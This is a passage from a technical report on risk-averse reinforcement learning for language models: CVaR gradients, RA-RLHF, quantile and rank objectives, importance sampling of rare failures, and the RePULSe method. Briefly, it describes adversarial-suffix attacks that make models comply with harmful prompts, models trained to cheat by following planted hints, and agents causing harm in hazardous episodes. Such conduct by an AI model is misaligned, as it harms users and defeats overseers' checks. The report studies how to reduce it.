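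A very small α can also make the CVaR insensitive to how often failures happen, because failures more common than α fill the whole tail. If C's disasters fell from 1% of rollouts to 0.1%, its CVaR at α = 0.1% would stay at −100. A sensible α is therefore a few times the current failure rate, and it should fall as that rate falls.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, setting α too high did more damage than setting it too low. They used RA-RLHF to train separate copies of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at fixed risk levels (α) from 10% to 90%, and then measured each copy's CVaR at other levels. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, the copy trained at 10% scored 8.48 over the worst 20% of answers, and the copy trained at 90% scored 5.57. Over the worst 80%, the 10% copy was still slightly ahead, by 9.14 to 8.74. On a task about writing positive film reviews, the 10% copy scored lower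 over the worst 80%, at 0.79 compared with 0.89 for the 90% copy, although both figures varied widely between runs.

The same paper argues that no single α suits every use, because medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing. It trains one policy that takes α as an input, so users can choose the level after training. On the harmfulness task at α = 20%, this policy scored 8.54, against 8.58 for a policy trained only for that level. However, the lowest α used in training was 10%, and a 1-in-10,000 failure would make up only a thousandth of that tail.

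The number of rollouts soon limits the benefit of lowering α further. A batch of 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of a 1-in-10,000 failure, and the failure then contributes nothing to the measured tail at any α.

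## Training a policy on its worst rollouts

A training algorithm improves a policy by following the gradient of its objective, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the objective fastest. A developer can compute the gradient of CVaR from a batch in a few lines of code, but it depends only on rollouts in the tail, so most of the batch goes unused. Published methods differ mainly in how they compensate for this.

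### The CVaR gradient

Policy-gradient algorithms rely on an identity about averages over a policy's own rollouts. Write θ for the parameters and $f(Y)$ for any number attached to a rollout $Y$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(Y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y)$ points in the direction that makes $Y$ more probable. Ordinary training uses the reward as $f(Y)$, so high-scoring rollouts become more probable at the expense of low-scoring ones. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward. This reduces noise without changing the average gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y)$ averages to zero over all rollouts.

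For CVaR, the derivation starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the maximum over η of $\eta - \mathbb{E}[(\eta - R)_+]/\alpha$. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and the second by $P(R \le \eta)/\alpha$ times that amount. The two effects balance when $P(R \le \eta) = \alpha$, so the best η is the α-quantile. Changing θ also moves this quantile, but the expression is flat in η at its maximum, so a small move has no first-order effect. The derivation can therefore hold η fixed and apply the identity to $f = -(\eta - R)_+/\alpha$:

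$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - R)_+\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y)\big].$$

Rollouts above η have no shortfall, so they don't affect the update. Each rollout below η gets a negative weight proportional to its shortfall, which makes it less probable. The probability it loses spreads over all other rollouts, whether excellent or mediocre.

To estimate this gradient from $B$ rollouts, an algorithm uses the α-quantile of the batch as η and gives each rollout at or below η the weight $(R - \eta)/(\alpha B)$. For example, suppose α is 20% and a batch of ten rollouts has rewards −6, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 7. The tail holds the two worst rollouts, the threshold is −1, and the CVaR estimate is (−6 − 1)/2 = −3.5. The rollout at −6 gets the weight (−6 + 1)/2 = −2.5. The other tail rollout lies exactly on the threshold and gets a weight of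 zero, so the whole gradient estimate comes from one rollout.

### Discarded rollouts and ignored successes

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two ways this slows learning. The first is that a fraction 1 − α of the rollouts contributes nothing. The variance of a gradient estimated from $N$ rollouts is roughly proportional to $s^2/(\alpha N)$, where $s^2$ is the average squared shortfall within the tail. If the shortfalls are similar, training at α = 1% needs 20 times as many rollouts as training at α = 20% for an equally precise gradient.

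The second problem is that the policy never learns from its successes, which Greenberg, Chow and colleagues called "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Suppose the ten rollouts all answer the same difficult prompt, and only the one that scores 7 handles it well. Ordinary training would make that answer more probable, but the CVaR gradient treats it the same as the answer that scores 0.

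The gradient can also vanish when the rollouts in the tail all have the same low score. If the worst rollout in the batch scored −1 instead of −6, both tail rollouts would lie on the threshold and all ten weights would be zero. Luo and Delage observed this in a maze where each step subtracts one point and a rollout ends after 100 steps. Early in training, the worst rollouts all had the same low score, and an algorithm using the plain CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable route.

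Greenberg and colleagues address this by training on the whole batch at first, so that the policy can learn from good rollouts, and then gradually lowering the risk level α towards its target. They combined this schedule with a sampler that draws difficult conditions more often. The table shows how the schedule affects the batch of ten.

| Risk level in use | Threshold η | CVaR estimate | Rollouts carrying gradient | Weight of the worst rollout |
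|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 2.0 | 9 | −1.3 |
| 50% | 2 | −0.8 | 4 | −1.6 |
| 20% | −1 | −3.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

At 100%, the algorithm subtracts the threshold of 7 from every reward, so the threshold acts as an ordinary baseline and the update is the usual one for average reward. The schedule only postpones the loss of data. At the end of training, the gradient again comes from a single rollout, but by then the policy may have learned what a good answer looks like.

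Another remedy, which Luo and Delage attribute to Mead and colleagues (2025), is to cap each reward $R$ at $\eta$ and maximise the average. This gives the same gradient as before, because $\min(R,\eta) = \eta - (\eta - R)_+$. The capped batch has one −6 and nine −1s, which average −1.5. Subtracting that average as a baseline and dividing by $\alpha B = 2$ gives the worst rollout a weight of −2.25 and each of the others +0.25. Every rollout now contributes, which reduces noise, but the one that scored 7 still gets the same weight as the one that scored 0.

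### RA-RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the gradual schedule to language models. Their method, RA-RLHF, starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that some of its answers are good from the start. In each iteration, the policy completes a batch of 128 prompts once each, a fixed reward model scores the completions, and the algorithm keeps only the $B_0$ lowest-scoring ones. With $B$ for the batch size, $i$ for the current iteration and $M$ for the total number, the schedule is

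$$B_0 = \Big\lceil B \cdot \max\big(\alpha,\; 1 - K(i - i_0)\big) \Big\rceil, \qquad K = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil \rho M \rceil - i_0}.$$

The algorithm keeps all $B = 128$ rollouts for the first $i_0 = 30$ iterations. It then reduces the number at a constant rate, reaching $\alpha B$ after ρ = 95% of the run, where α is the risk level. When the task is to continue film reviews positively, α is 40%, so the number falls to 52, and only about the last ten of 194 iterations use the full risk level. When the task is to continue Wikipedia comments without toxicity, α is 20% and the number falls to 26, so in both tasks the rollouts kept are far from rare.

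RA-RLHF then updates the policy on the selected rollouts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. PPO trains a critic, a second output of the network, to predict the reward. PPO then weights each token by its advantage, or how much better the result was than the critic predicted. RA-RLHF trains its critic on the selected rollouts and adjusts their advantages to average zero.

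Chaudhary and colleagues state the exact gradient, with weights proportional to $R - \eta$, but here they use what they call a simplified approach instead. In the batch of ten at α = 20%, the exact gradient makes the −6 rollout less probable and leaves the −1 rollout alone. RA-RLHF would keep both in the update. If the critic couldn't distinguish them in advance, it would predict their average, −3.5, for each. The −1 rollout would then score 2.5 points above its prediction, so the update would make it more probable even though it is the second-worst in the batch.

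A little algebra shows that this is a systematic effect and not just noise. If an algorithm subtracts some other number $b$ instead of η from the rewards in the tail, it follows

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le \eta\}(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \frac{\eta - b}{\alpha}\,\nabla_\theta P(R \le \eta).$$

The average reward of the tail is below η, so when $b$ is that average, the last term pushes the policy towards more rollouts below the threshold. This happens because the algorithm subtracts the baseline only from the worst rollouts. Subtracting a baseline from all rollouts, as capping does, is harmless.

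How much this matters depends on why the selected rollouts scored badly. If the prompt was difficult, the critic can predict the low score from the prompt. The extra term then disappears, and RA-RLHF is ordinary training on difficult prompts. In these tasks the prompts range from hostile to friendly, and the method draws only one completion per prompt, so prompt difficulty probably determines much of which rollouts are selected. RA-RLHF is therefore closer to average-reward training that gradually concentrates on difficult prompts than to training against rare bad answers.

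Chaudhary and colleagues also evaluate on difficult prompts. The tail of their test set consists of prompts that themselves score low (−2.5 or less for the film reviews), and they average the scores of the completions for those prompts. Most of their experiments use GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters. In the table, higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

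| Task and model | Untrained model | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts), GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are much larger than the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews is larger in absolute terms but only about twice its standard error. The result for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data in batches of eight.

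The test scores come from the same two classifiers that, according to the appendix, served as reward models in training, one scoring sentiment in the reviews and the other toxicity in the comments. The scores therefore don't measure whether people would find the answers better. In one example, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the prompt breaks off after "The acting". RA-RLHF continues with "was fantastic and I loved", and the result scores 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the RLHF continuation. The RA-RLHF continuation fits the task's goal but makes little sense in the review.

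The main measure that did not come from these classifiers was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text (lower is better). On the film reviews, it was 44.3 with RLHF and 47.4 with RA-RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues interpreted this as a slight loss of coherence, but they computed perplexity on a fixed set of positive reviews from the test data. It therefore measures how far the model has moved from real reviews, not whether the model's own text is coherent.

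Another problem is that RA-RLHF improved the average as well as the tail, when a tail objective should normally give up some average reward. With GPT-J, the average score over all prompts rose from 1.01 to 1.24. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered α from 40% to 20% with GPT-2, the average rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. One explanation is that difficult prompts leave more room for improvement. Another is that RA-RLHF lets the policy move further from the reference model, since it uses only the selected rollouts to apply the KL penalty and adjust its strength. Comparing policies at equal divergence from the reference model would distinguish these explanations.

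### Learning the threshold

Liu and colleagues optimise Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula directly instead of sorting a batch. A small network with parameters ω predicts the threshold $\eta_\omega(x,\alpha)$ from the prompt and the risk level, and training adjusts this network and the policy together. The threshold's gradient is

$$\nabla_\omega J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{G \le \eta_\omega\}\Big)\nabla_\omega \eta_\omega\right].$$

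At α = 20%, each answer above the threshold raises it by one unit, and each answer at or below the threshold lowers it by four. These changes cancel when one answer in five is at or below the threshold, as in the batch of ten, where eight answers raise it by a total of eight units and two lower it by the same amount.

Their reward is the regularised reward $G$, which already includes the KL penalty, so the penalty sits inside the tail measure. Because $G$ depends on the policy's own probabilities, the policy gradient gains an extra term:

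$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\eta_\omega - \frac{(\eta_\omega - G)_+ + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le \eta_\omega\}}{\alpha}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x,\alpha)\right].$$

The leading $\eta_\omega$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it acts as a baseline and averages out. The β term makes each answer in the tail count as β points worse than its regularised reward. This term would apply to every answer and cancel under an average-reward objective, but here it applies only to the tail. The term is small at Liu and colleagues' setting of β = 0.05.

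Putting the penalty inside the tail has a larger consequence for good answers. The penalty on an answer above the threshold doesn't affect the objective until it lowers the answer's regularised reward to the threshold. Suppose an answer scores one point above the threshold. At β = 0.05, the penalty cancels that point only when the log probability ratio reaches 20, where the policy is almost 500 million times more likely than the reference model to write the answer. PPO still limits the size of each update, but the penalty does almost nothing to keep the probabilities of good answers close to the reference model's.

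Liu and colleagues make the risk level α an input to the policy by adding five sets of small adjustments to the model's attention layers and a gating network that uses α to decide how to mix them. This adds about 1% more parameters to Pythia-70M. Each training round draws eight prompts, a risk level for each prompt from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and 32 answers per prompt. At 10%, the tail for each prompt therefore holds about three answers.

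Changing the α given to the trained policy changes its behaviour. Liu and colleagues varied only this input on the harmfulness task and measured the worst 20% of answers. The score fell from 8.55 at α = 16% to 6.12 at α = 46%. Stating the risk level in words in the prompt worked less well than adjusting the parameters.

They also prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves the objective, but which need not be the best policy. Their bounds on the squared error of the gradient estimates grow as $1/\alpha_{\min}^2$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the lowest risk level in training. Lowering $\alpha_{\min}$ from 10% to 1% would therefore raise the bounds a hundredfold. Part of each bound shrinks only with more prompts, not with more answers per prompt.

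When trained for one risk level at a time, the learned-threshold algorithm scored higher than RA-RLHF in most comparisons. This fits the analysis above, since the algorithm weights answers by their shortfall. But the test was also biased towards the algorithm, because it measured per-prompt tails, which the algorithm optimises and RA-RLHF does not. The next table gives average scores for the worst 20% of answers on the harmfulness task. The standard deviations for the trained models are about 0.2.

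| Model | Untrained | RA-RLHF trained at α = 20% | Risk-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −2.83 | 8.58 | 8.54 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −2.78 | 8.57 | 8.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −2.70 | 8.63 | 8.68 |

The two policies thus match closely on the larger models, as they do on Pythia-70M. It is harder to explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores almost the same as Pythia-70M both before and after training, since it has more than 100 times as many parameters and is instruction-tuned. The cost model that produced these scores also supplied the training signal, and it seems largely insensitive to the differences between a very weak model and a capable one.

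Liu and colleagues checked the Pythia-70M results with a separate judge, Google's Gemma 4 model. On the harmfulness task, the judge never preferred the untrained model to the risk-conditioned one, but it preferred the separately trained RA-RLHF policies in 52% to 56% of comparisons. The improvement over the untrained model therefore holds under a judge other than the training scorer. However, the baselines did not include ordinary RLHF, so the results give little evidence of how much of that improvement comes from the tail objective.

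### Quantile gradients

A policy can also follow the gradient of a quantile directly. By definition, $F_\theta(q_\alpha) = \alpha$, where $F_\theta(z)$ is the share of rollouts scoring $z$ or less. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, q_\alpha = -\frac{1}{f_\theta(q_\alpha)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R \le q_\alpha\}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y)\big],$$

where $f_\theta(q_\alpha)$ is the density of rewards at the quantile. The density is difficult to estimate, but it only scales the step and doesn't change its direction. All rollouts at or below the quantile get the same weight, so in the batch of ten the −1 rollout counts as much as the −6 one. Luo and Delage cite Jiang and colleagues (2022) for a gradient of this kind, and note that it also uses only an α fraction of the rollouts.

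CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, so its gradient is the average of their gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \nabla_\theta\, q_u\, du = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{q_\alpha} \nabla_\theta F_\theta(z)\, dz.$$

The density cancels in the second step, so the CVaR gradient doesn't require an estimate of it. The further a rollout falls below the threshold, the more of these quantiles it counts towards, so the equal weights add up to a weight proportional to its shortfall.

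Luo and Delage use this relationship to learn from the discarded data. Their objective is a weighted sum of CVaR and the average of the quantiles below α. The two are equal, so the target doesn't change, but the quantile term can be learned differently. The quantiles of a long rollout's total reward can be estimated step by step, as ordinary reinforcement learning estimates averages, so every step of every rollout contributes.

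The algorithm trains a network to predict, for each state, the quantiles of the reward still to come. For each rollout, it draws a level between 0 and α and uses the predicted quantile at that level as a target for the total reward. After each step, it subtracts the reward received from the target and finds the level at which the predicted quantile matches the remainder. It then compares the outcome of the next action with the prediction at that level. In the simplest version, at a level of 20%, an outcome above the prediction adds 0.2 to the action's weight and an outcome below it subtracts 0.8, so successes reinforce the actions that led to them. This term's coefficient can shrink to zero during training, leaving the plain CVaR gradient.

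Luo and Delage tested the combination on three control tasks, with 20 rollouts per update and ten runs of each method. In the maze, where the plain CVaR gradient had failed, the combined method quickly settled on a longer route that avoided a square with a highly variable reward. Return capping also earned high rewards there but didn't find the safe route in every run, even though it received the correct threshold in advance. In a second task, a spacecraft that landed on the right received a large additional random reward with a mean of zero. Only the combined method came close to landing on the left every time.

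Luo and Delage acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. The tasks also suit the method, because rewards arrive at every step. A language model usually receives one score for a finished answer, so the network would have to predict the quantiles of that score from a partial answer.

### Ranks within a group

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, replace the threshold with ranks. Their objective draws $k$ rollouts, sorts their rewards from worst to best, and takes a weighted sum:

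$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j R_{(j:k)}\right],$$

where $R_{(j:k)}$ is the $j$-th lowest of the $k$ rewards. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of one half on each of the two lowest of ten gives an approximation to the 20% CVaR, and all the weight on the highest rank gives the expected best of $k$.

A rollout's weight in the gradient is the average value of all possible groups of $k$ from the batch that contain it, minus the average value of those that don't. Suppose the objective is the expected worst of five, applied to the batch of ten. Every group containing the −6 rollout has a worst reward of −6, while the groups without it average −0.33, so its weight is −5.67 before a common scaling factor. The −1 rollout has a weight of −0.11. The other eight have positive weights, between +0.44 and +0.78, because each takes a place in the group that a worse rollout could have filled.

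All ten rollouts contribute to the gradient, which makes the estimate less dependent on one or two of them. But the five rollouts that score 3 or more all get a weight of exactly +0.78, because the only group whose worst reward is at least 3 contains all five. The objective still doesn't depend on how good the best rollouts are, however its gradient is estimated.

The estimates are unbiased for the chosen group size, but a finite group only approximates CVaR. Parmas and colleagues tested this on a simple problem where they could calculate the exact gradient of the 20% CVaR. Larger groups reduced the bias but increased the variance. The computation takes about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000 rewards and changes only the numbers that an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm receives.

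Their language-model experiments mostly concern the opposite tail. On mathematics problems, they rewarded the average of the best few answers in a group, which raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Combining this with a length penalty based on the lowest ranks of a group shortened answers considerably without reducing the solve rate much, whereas simply adding the two rewards worked poorly.

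RiskPO (Ren et al., 2025) gives extra weight to the lower tail of a language model's rewards so that the policy learns more from problems it usually fails. It trains on verifiable rewards for mathematics and coding problems and uses no reward model. Pass-or-fail rewards often make the gradient vanish. If a policy solves a problem 70% of the time, the worst 20% of its answers all score zero, which is also the threshold for the tail, so they provide no gradient. RiskPO therefore groups problems into bundles and scores each bundle as a whole. A bundle of five one-point problems can score anything from 0 to 5, so scores in the tail can vary and provide a gradient. The reported gains in reasoning cannot come from the errors of a learned reward model, but wrong answers to mathematics problems are common and mild, unlike the rare catastrophic failures this report covers.

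## Getting enough rare failures to train on

If a policy fails once in 10,000 rollouts, a batch of 512 rollouts contains at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.9999^{512}$, or about 5%. In the other 95% of batches, even a tail objective has no failure to learn from. If training lowers the failure rate to one in 100,000, only about one batch in 200 contains a failure.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a low-scoring answer loses probability directly only when the policy samples it. Otherwise it loses probability only if other answers gain some, or if training on similar answers generalises to it. A simple model shows how much this slows training. Give the policy a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and let $p$ be the probability of the failure. The failure appears in a fraction $p$ of rollouts, so average-reward training lowers $\log p$ at a rate proportional to $p$:

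$$\frac{d \log p}{dt} = -kp \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 + k p_0 t}.$$

Each halving of the failure rate takes twice as long as the one before. Real networks generalise between answers and can reduce failures faster, but the curve resembles the results of the two-token experiment described earlier, in which standard methods improved quickly at first and then almost stopped improving.

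Failures this rare do occur in released models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer, and complied at least once with 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of these apparent failures may be errors by the model that judged the answers, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one failure on 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

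### Sampling failures more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a different distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and multiplies each result by a weight that undoes the change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi}\big[f(Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(Y)}{q(Y)}\, f(Y)\right].$$

If $q$ produces the 1-in-10,000 failure 10% of the time, a batch of 512 rollouts contains about 51 failures, each with a weight of 0.001. That is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 570,000 rollouts for the same precision.

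A natural choice of $q$ tilts the policy towards low rewards. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow this tilted distribution from statistical physics. Written for rewards, it is

$$q_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda r(x,y)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor $e^{-\lambda r}$ is also the weight that the exponential risk measure gives each rollout. If failures score −7 and everything else scores 3, λ = 0.7 raises the 1-in-10,000 failure to about 10%. Exact sampling is usually impractical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so developers need a model that approximates the tilted distribution.

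A poor approximation makes the weights uneven, so the estimate can be correct on average but wrong in almost every batch. Suppose the failure comes in two equally likely forms, and the sampler produces one of them 10% of the time and the other once in a million. Almost every batch contains only the first form and gives an estimate of half the true failure rate. About one batch in 2,000 contains the second form, with a weight of 50, and gives an estimate nearly 1,000 times too high.

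Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They explain that language models are prone to it because the weight of a text is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the policy gives each of 100 tokens just 1.1 times the probability that the sampler gives it, the text has a weight of almost 14,000. They monitor the problem with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is the number of equally weighted rollouts that would be about as informative. In the example with two forms of failure, it is about 460 for a typical batch of 512 and about 100 for a batch that includes the second form. The typical batch therefore appears to have good coverage even though it misses half of the failures.

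Angell and colleagues keep the importance weights from becoming extreme by sampling from a distribution close to the original model's. They make a model unsafe by adding a vector to its internal activations, then either blend its token probabilities with the original's or switch to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

### Making the environment more dangerous

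Training is harder than estimation because the sampler has to change with the policy. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023), a tutorial from simulation research, updates the sampling distribution only occasionally to save work. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg and colleagues instead refit it after every batch with the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding rare events.

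Their sampler controls the conditions of an episode, not the policy's actions. In a driving game, the policy follows another car whose driver makes 20 random choices per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.2% each time. After each batch, the sampler adjusts the other driver's probabilities to make the conditions in the worst episodes more likely. If few episodes fall in the true tail, it uses the worst 20% of the batch instead, so it approaches the tail in stages. A fifth of every batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the policy's weaknesses change.

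An episode's weight is the probability of its conditions under the original distribution divided by their probability under the sampler's. Greenberg and colleagues clip this weight to between 1/5 and 5. If the sampler raised hard braking to 5%, an episode with one hard brake would have a weight of about 0.1, which clipping would raise to 0.2. Clipping biases the objective towards caution but prevents a few extreme weights from dominating an update.

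At α = 1%, the full method had 28% lower CVaR cost in the driving game than the alternatives. In a maze where a guard sometimes charges a toll on the short route, the policy learned the safe route only when training combined the sampler with the gradual risk schedule described earlier. With the schedule alone, it learned the short route, and with the sampler alone, it failed in the same way as plain CVaR training. Greenberg and colleagues also prove that sampling exactly from the tail would reduce the gradient's variance to at most α times its usual value, though a real sampler reduces it less.

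For this method, the developer must be able to adjust the environment's dangerous conditions and must know their probabilities. Simulators for language-model agents can meet this requirement. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) train agents on harmless requests in which a hidden hazard sometimes makes the obvious action harmful. On two of their benchmarks, the hazard is present in 10% of episodes at deployment but 40% in training. To correct for this, hazardous episodes need a weight of 0.25 and the others 1.5.

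Training on more hazards did not make agents safer under an average-reward objective. Better sampling makes an objective easier to estimate, but the result still depends on the objective. On one of these benchmarks, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31% of hazardous episodes before training and in 86% after training with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each rollout relative to others for the same prompt. Reweighting had restored an average in which every check slightly lowers reward and disasters are rare. After training with exponential weights on the worst rollouts, the harm rate was 0%. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate was 34% before training, 86% after GRPO and 28% after training with the exponential weights.

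When a language model simply answers a prompt, the prompt is the only condition a developer can adjust. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) adjusts it by tilting the distribution of prompts. But if a failure comes from an unlucky choice of words on an ordinary prompt, a sampler has to change how the answer is generated.

### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe (October 2025), trains a second language model to do this. Its target is the tilted distribution $\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}$, which favours answers that score badly and that the current policy might plausibly write. (Zhao and colleagues write β for λ.) The second model, $q_\xi$, can start as a copy of the policy. One update has four steps:

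1. $q_\xi$ writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each answer gets the weight $\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}/q_\xi(y \mid x)$, rescaled so that the weights for each prompt sum to one.
3. These weighted answers train $q_\xi$ to match σ more closely.
4. The policy writes its own answers, and its parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

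The left-hand term is ordinary training on average reward with a baseline $b$. The other term makes the bad answers less probable, and γ sets its strength. Values of 0.1 to 0.2 usually worked best, since higher values reduced average return too much.

Zhao and colleagues wanted the sampler to produce many kinds of bad output, so they chose a training loss that heavily penalises missing any answer to which σ gives substantial probability. If all the sampled answers to a prompt were identical, a simpler version of the loss made that answer still more likely, and the sampler could get stuck on it. The version they adopted does not update the sampler in that case.

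RePULSe removes the slowdown in the simple model above. Its weights sum to one however rare failures are, so if bad answers dominate σ, each halving of their probability takes about as long as the last, but only while the sampler still produces them.

RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update instead of one. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates as the other methods.

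### Results on small models

RePULSe reduced swear words the most in the two-token experiment. Average reward was a poor measure of quality there, because the experiment had no KL penalty and the policy ended up continuing "This man is a" with phrases such as "member member". With a strong KL penalty, the answers became varied and sensible, and RePULSe still had a lower failure rate than average-reward training with an extra penalty on low scores, at a similar average return.

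The larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial.

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Rollouts per batch | 250 | 80 |
| Score that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Test rollouts per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Zhao and colleagues trained each method with many settings and plotted average return, including the KL penalty, against the rate of bad outputs. They compared the methods by their frontiers, meaning the settings that no other setting of the same method beat on both measures. On SmolLM, RePULSe had the better frontier at low rates of bad output, where a shortage of failures should hurt the other methods most. It also had the better frontier on Llama. One of the other methods was a version of RePULSe that sampled from the policy itself, so the gain appears to come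 from the learned sampler and not just from the extra loss.

The frontiers looked similar when CVaR replaced the failure rate, with α = 0.01% for SmolLM and 0.3% for Llama. But the CVaR for each SmolLM run came from only five answers, which is 0.01% of the 50,000 test rollouts.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models using ten harmful prompts. For each prompt, they used an optimiser to search for a ten-token suffix that would make the model comply, then sampled 1,000 answers to the altered prompt. They counted the attack as successful if any answer scored below the cutoff. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though on Llama mainly when γ was high. Ten prompts are too few for a precise comparison, and the answers were scored with the same reward model used in training.

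### Where the search can fail

RePULSe searches only for outputs that the reward model scores low, so it does nothing about failures the reward model misses. The failure rates in the larger experiments also leave out these failures, because those rates rely on the same reward model.

It is also unclear how well the method scales. Zhao and colleagues used strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge on their limited hardware. With weaker penalties, competing methods that made twice as many updates performed far better. Zhao and colleagues also expect the sampler to work less well when the starting model rarely fails, because it then has few bad answers to learn from. For estimation, Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a differentiable signal to guide their sampler towards the rare event before it has produced any examples.

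Lowering the probability of bad text can also damage a model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained Qwen3-4B to cheat by following planted hints to wrong answers, then tried to remove this behavior. Gradient ascent, which uses the same kind of loss as RePULSe's extra term, cut cheating from 72% to 0.6%. But accuracy fell to 0.7% on questions with hints, and from 47% to 40% on ordinary questions. RePULSe's average-reward term may protect against this, but He and colleagues also trained on normal answers to preserve ability, and accuracy still fell.

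The paper's own method, PEARL, cuts off stored bad answers at a random point, has the policy continue from there, and rewards it for recovering. This reduced cheating to 1.6% and kept accuracy at 48% with hints and 50% without. The policy writes every continuation itself, so it learns what to do instead of cheating. However, PEARL needs a supply of bad answers, which came from a model that cheated most of the time.

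RePULSe trains its sampler to write harmful text. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable sampler could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it, though they note that anyone could build something similar by training a model on negated rewards.

A search for the lowest scores also finds good answers that the reward model has scored too low. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 is a real failure that scores −7, and one in 100,000 is a good answer wrongly scored at −9. The table shows the share of their combined weight that falls on the good answers.

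| Weighting | Share on false alarms |
|---|---|
| Equal weight below a cutoff of −5 | 9% |
| CVaR gradient with η = 0 | 11% |
| Tilt with λ = 0.7 | 29% |
| Tilt with λ = 5 | 99.95% |

RePULSe generally worked best with λ between 5 and 30. With a perfect sampler and λ = 5, training would have to halve the false alarms' probability about 11 times before real failures received equal weight. Until then, the policy would be unlearning those good answers, and probably similar ones.

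The actual samplers were imperfect, but their outputs suggest that this happens to some degree. They mostly produced harmful answers to harmful prompts and tended to produce nonsense for harmless ones, though some answers to harmless prompts were close to normal, such as Llama's instructions for using a plunger. Because the weights sum to one for every prompt, RePULSe pushes just as hard against these answers to harmless prompts as against instructions for stealing a car.

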